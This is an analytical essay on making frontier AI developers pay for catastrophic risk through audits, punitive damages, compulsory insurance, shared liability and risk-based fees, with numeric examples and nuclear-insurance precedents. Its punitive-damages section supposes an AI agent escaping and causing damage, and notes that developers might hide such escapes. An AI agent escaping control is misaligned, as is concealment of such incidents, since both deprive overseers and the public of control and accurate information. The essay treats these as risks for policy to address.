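### Audits by law and by accord

The main argument for compulsory audits is that a developer can dismiss evaluators it has invited voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest among the state laws that the Future of Life Institute lists, because it requires independent audits. The institute's reviewers warned that such laws will matter only if the authorities enforce them rigorously and don't let compliance become a formality.

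The White House accord of 29 September covers more of the largest companies but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. xAI failed the institute's index, as did DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not sign the accord. Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thought this plausible, which suggests the accord requires less than Altman had promised two and a half weeks before it.

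An audit's value also depends on what question the auditor has to answer. An auditor who only checked whether a developer followed its own safety framework couldn't tell A from B. One who had to estimate the developer's risk independently, and publish the estimate beside the developer's own, would be much harder to satisfy. METR may have enough access at Anthropic to attempt this, although information about the model's design is off limits and could affect the estimate.

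## Liability and insurance before any large loss

Even if a developer ignores its auditors, victims could sue it if its model caused a disaster, and the prospect of paying them might make it careful beforehand. This threat is too weak for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion risks causing a $5 trillion loss. Even if every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes, the company can lose only $800 billion, or 16% of the damage. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5 billion a year to the public but only $800 million to the company's owners. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, the owners have no financial reason to pay for it.

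Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the harm exceeds the injurer's assets, and shows that such injurers tend to take too little care. They also have little reason to limit the size of a disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, further harm makes no difference to its finances. For example, a developer worth $800 billion loses $800 billion whether the disaster costs $1 trillion or $5 trillion.

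Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits work better than safety regulation when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape being sued. All three conditions apply to AI developers, so neither approach fits them well by itself.

### Four ways to charge earlier

Several proposals would make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, or make more of them pay after one.

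| Charge | What triggers payment | Who estimates the risk | How the developer's incentive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | A smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe | A court, afterwards | Smaller accidents become much more expensive |
| Compulsory insurance | The start of each policy | An insurer, beforehand | Safer developers pay less, if the insurer can identify them |
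| Joint liability | A catastrophe that costs more than the responsible developer can pay | Nobody directly; a formula sets each rival's share | Each developer has a reason to watch the others |
| Fee on estimated risk | Each year's estimate | The government | Every reduction in the estimate saves money |

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that American law can't currently handle catastrophic risk from AI because most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victims' compensation, when a smaller harm is connected with an uninsurable risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

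Suppose an AI agent escapes and does $10 million of damage, but had a 1 in 500 chance of causing the $5 trillion loss instead. The developer could not have paid $4.2 trillion of that loss, so the court would add 1/500 of that amount, $8.4 billion, in punitive damages. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the lower figure used earlier for such escapes, the court would add only $42 million. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, experts could have argued for either sum before a jury. The larger award might not survive an appeal, because it would be 840 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

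Such awards might also lead developers to prevent only the accidents that people can sue over. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies could eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer might stop its agents from damaging other companies' computers but do nothing to stop a model from helping terrorists. Weil therefore wants the size of the award to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A developer that expects to owe $8.4 billion for an escape would also have a strong reason to hide the escape.

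Some catastrophes may happen without an earlier, smaller accident for which a court could punish the developer. Weil concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout adds that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find. Trout argues that fees based on accurate risk estimates would lead to less litigation and make it clearer to developers what to fix.

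### Insurance on the nuclear model

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and promised government help with losses above the insured amount. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

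Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes something similar for AI. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap set by law. The rule would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them, so somebody would again have to judge how close a near miss came to catastrophe. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful.

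The available cover is far smaller than that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the most that any one company can buy at about $20 billion. In the example, that much cover would raise the share of the loss that the developer and its insurers could pay from 16% to 16.4%.

Trout used to treat inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but he changed his mind. He found that the largest developers could pay $20 billion themselves, although he thought that bill might bankrupt several start-ups. He considered Anthropic a borderline case, but it now has far more than $20 billion on hand. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks the bigger reasons for carelessness are the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the damage that one company's disaster would do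 to all the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

His case for insurance therefore depends on insurers acting as inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends engineers to power stations and adds a surcharge to the premium when they find problems. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

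### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making all the leading developers cover whatever the responsible one can't pay. If five developers were each worth $800 billion, they could together pay $4 trillion of the $5 trillion loss. The careless developer could still lose only its own $800 billion. But cutting its yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points would reduce its four rivals' combined expected losses by $3.2 billion a year, so they might demand inspections or share their safety tools.

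The five probably couldn't raise $4 trillion, because a disaster that large would reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay. Friedman would base each rival's share on riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Developers A and B would owe the same share if they were the same size, even though B is fifty times as dangerous.

The nuclear industry has already tried joint liability. Since 1975, American reactor operators have had to contribute to the costs of one another's worst accidents, but only after they happen. Trout points out that the operators set up no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The possibility of having to pay after an accident seems to have been too remote to make them monitor each other.

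### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

Insurance can make a company less careful. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of cover for a fixed premium. Without the policy, a precaution that cut the annual chance of a $2 billion loss by one percentage point would save the developer $20 million a year on average. Once it is insured, the precaution saves it nothing. The incentive returns if the insurer can observe the precaution and reduce the premium. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and discourage care when they can't. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better in the second case, according to the paper's working version (Shavell 2004).

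The evidence that Trout reviews is mixed. In an American study, drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies pollute more, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the danger. Some cyber insurers have reduced their own losses by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach, which doesn't help the victims.

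Trout expects insurers to work hardest at prevention when they have a few large customers, face losses big enough to threaten them, and specialise in one industry. A monopoly can also help, because the insurer has no competitors who could benefit from the safety research it pays for. The law should also make it clear who pays, so that preventing harm is a better investment than disputing claims.

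He therefore recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would add no outside scrutiny. A broad requirement for about $100 million of cover would achieve much less, because insurers would spread their effort over many customers, set a rough price, and wait for claims before learning whether it was right.

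Trout found little cover for AI catastrophes in late 2025. Ordinary business policies probably covered most small accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but insurers were adding more exclusions for AI. Nearly all policies also excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount. He expected the market to fail above $500 million. Anthropic's warning to investors about insurers' limited capacity suggests that the largest risks were still hard to insure in October 2026.

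Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Their buyers receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes. An earthquake bond can pay out according to the measured strength of the shaking, but an AI bond would need a definition of catastrophe clear enough to prevent years of legal dispute.

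### Pricing a loss that has never occurred

Insurers prefer risks that are random, limited in size and possible to calculate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on criteria from 1982 that include the size of the largest possible loss and how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't. AI catastrophes are hard to insure by both criteria, because the losses could be extremely large and developers know more about their systems than insurers do.

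Nuclear insurers had to set prices with almost no accidents to learn from. A 1981 study cited by Trout inferred from their premiums that they were charging as if serious core damage happened once in 400 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core melt in 20,000. Trout reports that the insurers' figure fit later accident data better, but this depends on the period and on what counts as an accident. If only core melts count, the insurers' figure was five times too high and the official one ten times too low over the first 4,000 reactor-years worldwide. Over all 15,000, the insurers' figure was more than twelve times too high and the official one only four times too low. Premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the insurers may not have believed the risk was as high as 1 in 400.

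Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses.

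Trout concludes that insurers price dangers they recognise fairly well, even when the odds are uncertain, and he cites steady profits in nuclear and cyber insurance. But those profits are weak evidence about the rarest losses. An insurer that charges far too little to cover a rare loss makes money every year until that loss happens, like the hedge fund mimic. Supervisors may also miss the mistake. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, so an insurer could meet the requirement and still be unable to pay for a disaster with A's yearly chance of 0.1%.

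An insurer would also have to tell A from B. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price each AI company's technology and may rely on cruder facts, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. A premium based on size would discourage both developers from growing but wouldn't reward A for being safer. Insurers could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked particular safeguards, as some cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication.

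### A premium, a budget and a limit

Risk budgets, risk limits and premiums all depend on an estimate of risk, but they differ in who suffers if it is too low. Suppose B's yearly risk of a $2 billion loss is 5%, but everyone estimates it at 0.1%. Under a budget or a limit, the mistake lets B do more, and no outsider loses money by accepting it. An insurer that sold B a $2 billion policy would charge $2 million a year, before costs and profit, when it should charge $100 million. It would lose $98 million a year on average, so it has good reason to question B's figures.

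That discipline is weaker than it sounds, because in 95 years out of 100 the insurer keeps the $2 million, and whoever agreed the price may have moved on before the loss arrives. If one insurer estimates the risk at 5% and another at 0.1%, B will buy the cheaper policy from the second. A single compulsory insurer would prevent this. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because mutuals have a good record of preventing losses and could borrow engineers from the developers. But then the developers themselves would lose money on a low estimate. Each would have reason to challenge its rivals' estimates, though all would benefit from lower premiums until a loss occurred.

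### Losses that no insurer would survive

American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to need, which wouldn't cover a $5 trillion loss even if they spent all of it on one disaster. Much like the developer, a single insurer has no financial reason to worry more about a $5 trillion disaster than a $3 billion one, because if it has sold a $2 billion policy, it loses $2 billion either way. If a disaster killed everyone, the insurer would pay nothing because nobody would be left to make a claim.

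Trout answers that the smaller and larger catastrophes may share some causes, so preventing one should help prevent the other. Better isolation of test models would probably help prevent both. But a filter that stops expensive frauds would reduce an insurer's losses and do little to prevent extinction.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers fees according to their risk, and return the money to the industry for research on reducing that risk. Developers would pay in advance, so the fee would work as a tax on risk even for an existential catastrophe, after which no one could pay or collect a claim.

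In the opening example, the fee could be the yearly chance of the disaster multiplied by the $4.2 trillion that the developer couldn't pay. Cutting the chance by 0.1 percentage points would then save the developer $4.2 billion in fees, on top of the $800 million it already stood to gain. The total is the $5 billion that the precaution is worth to the public, so the developer would be willing to spend $2 billion on it.

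At A's 0.1% risk, the fee would be $4.2 billion a year, and at B's 5% it would be $210 billion, which would probably shut B down. But if the estimate for A could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, its fee could be anywhere from $420 million to $42 billion, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure. Governments have rarely tried to price risk this way. Trout notes that the American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge essentially flat rates, and that the fund for oil spills relies on a fixed tax per barrel, however careful the company is. He suggests that prediction markets might eventually help to set the fee, though traders would have little financial reason to bet on human extinction because they could not collect their winnings.
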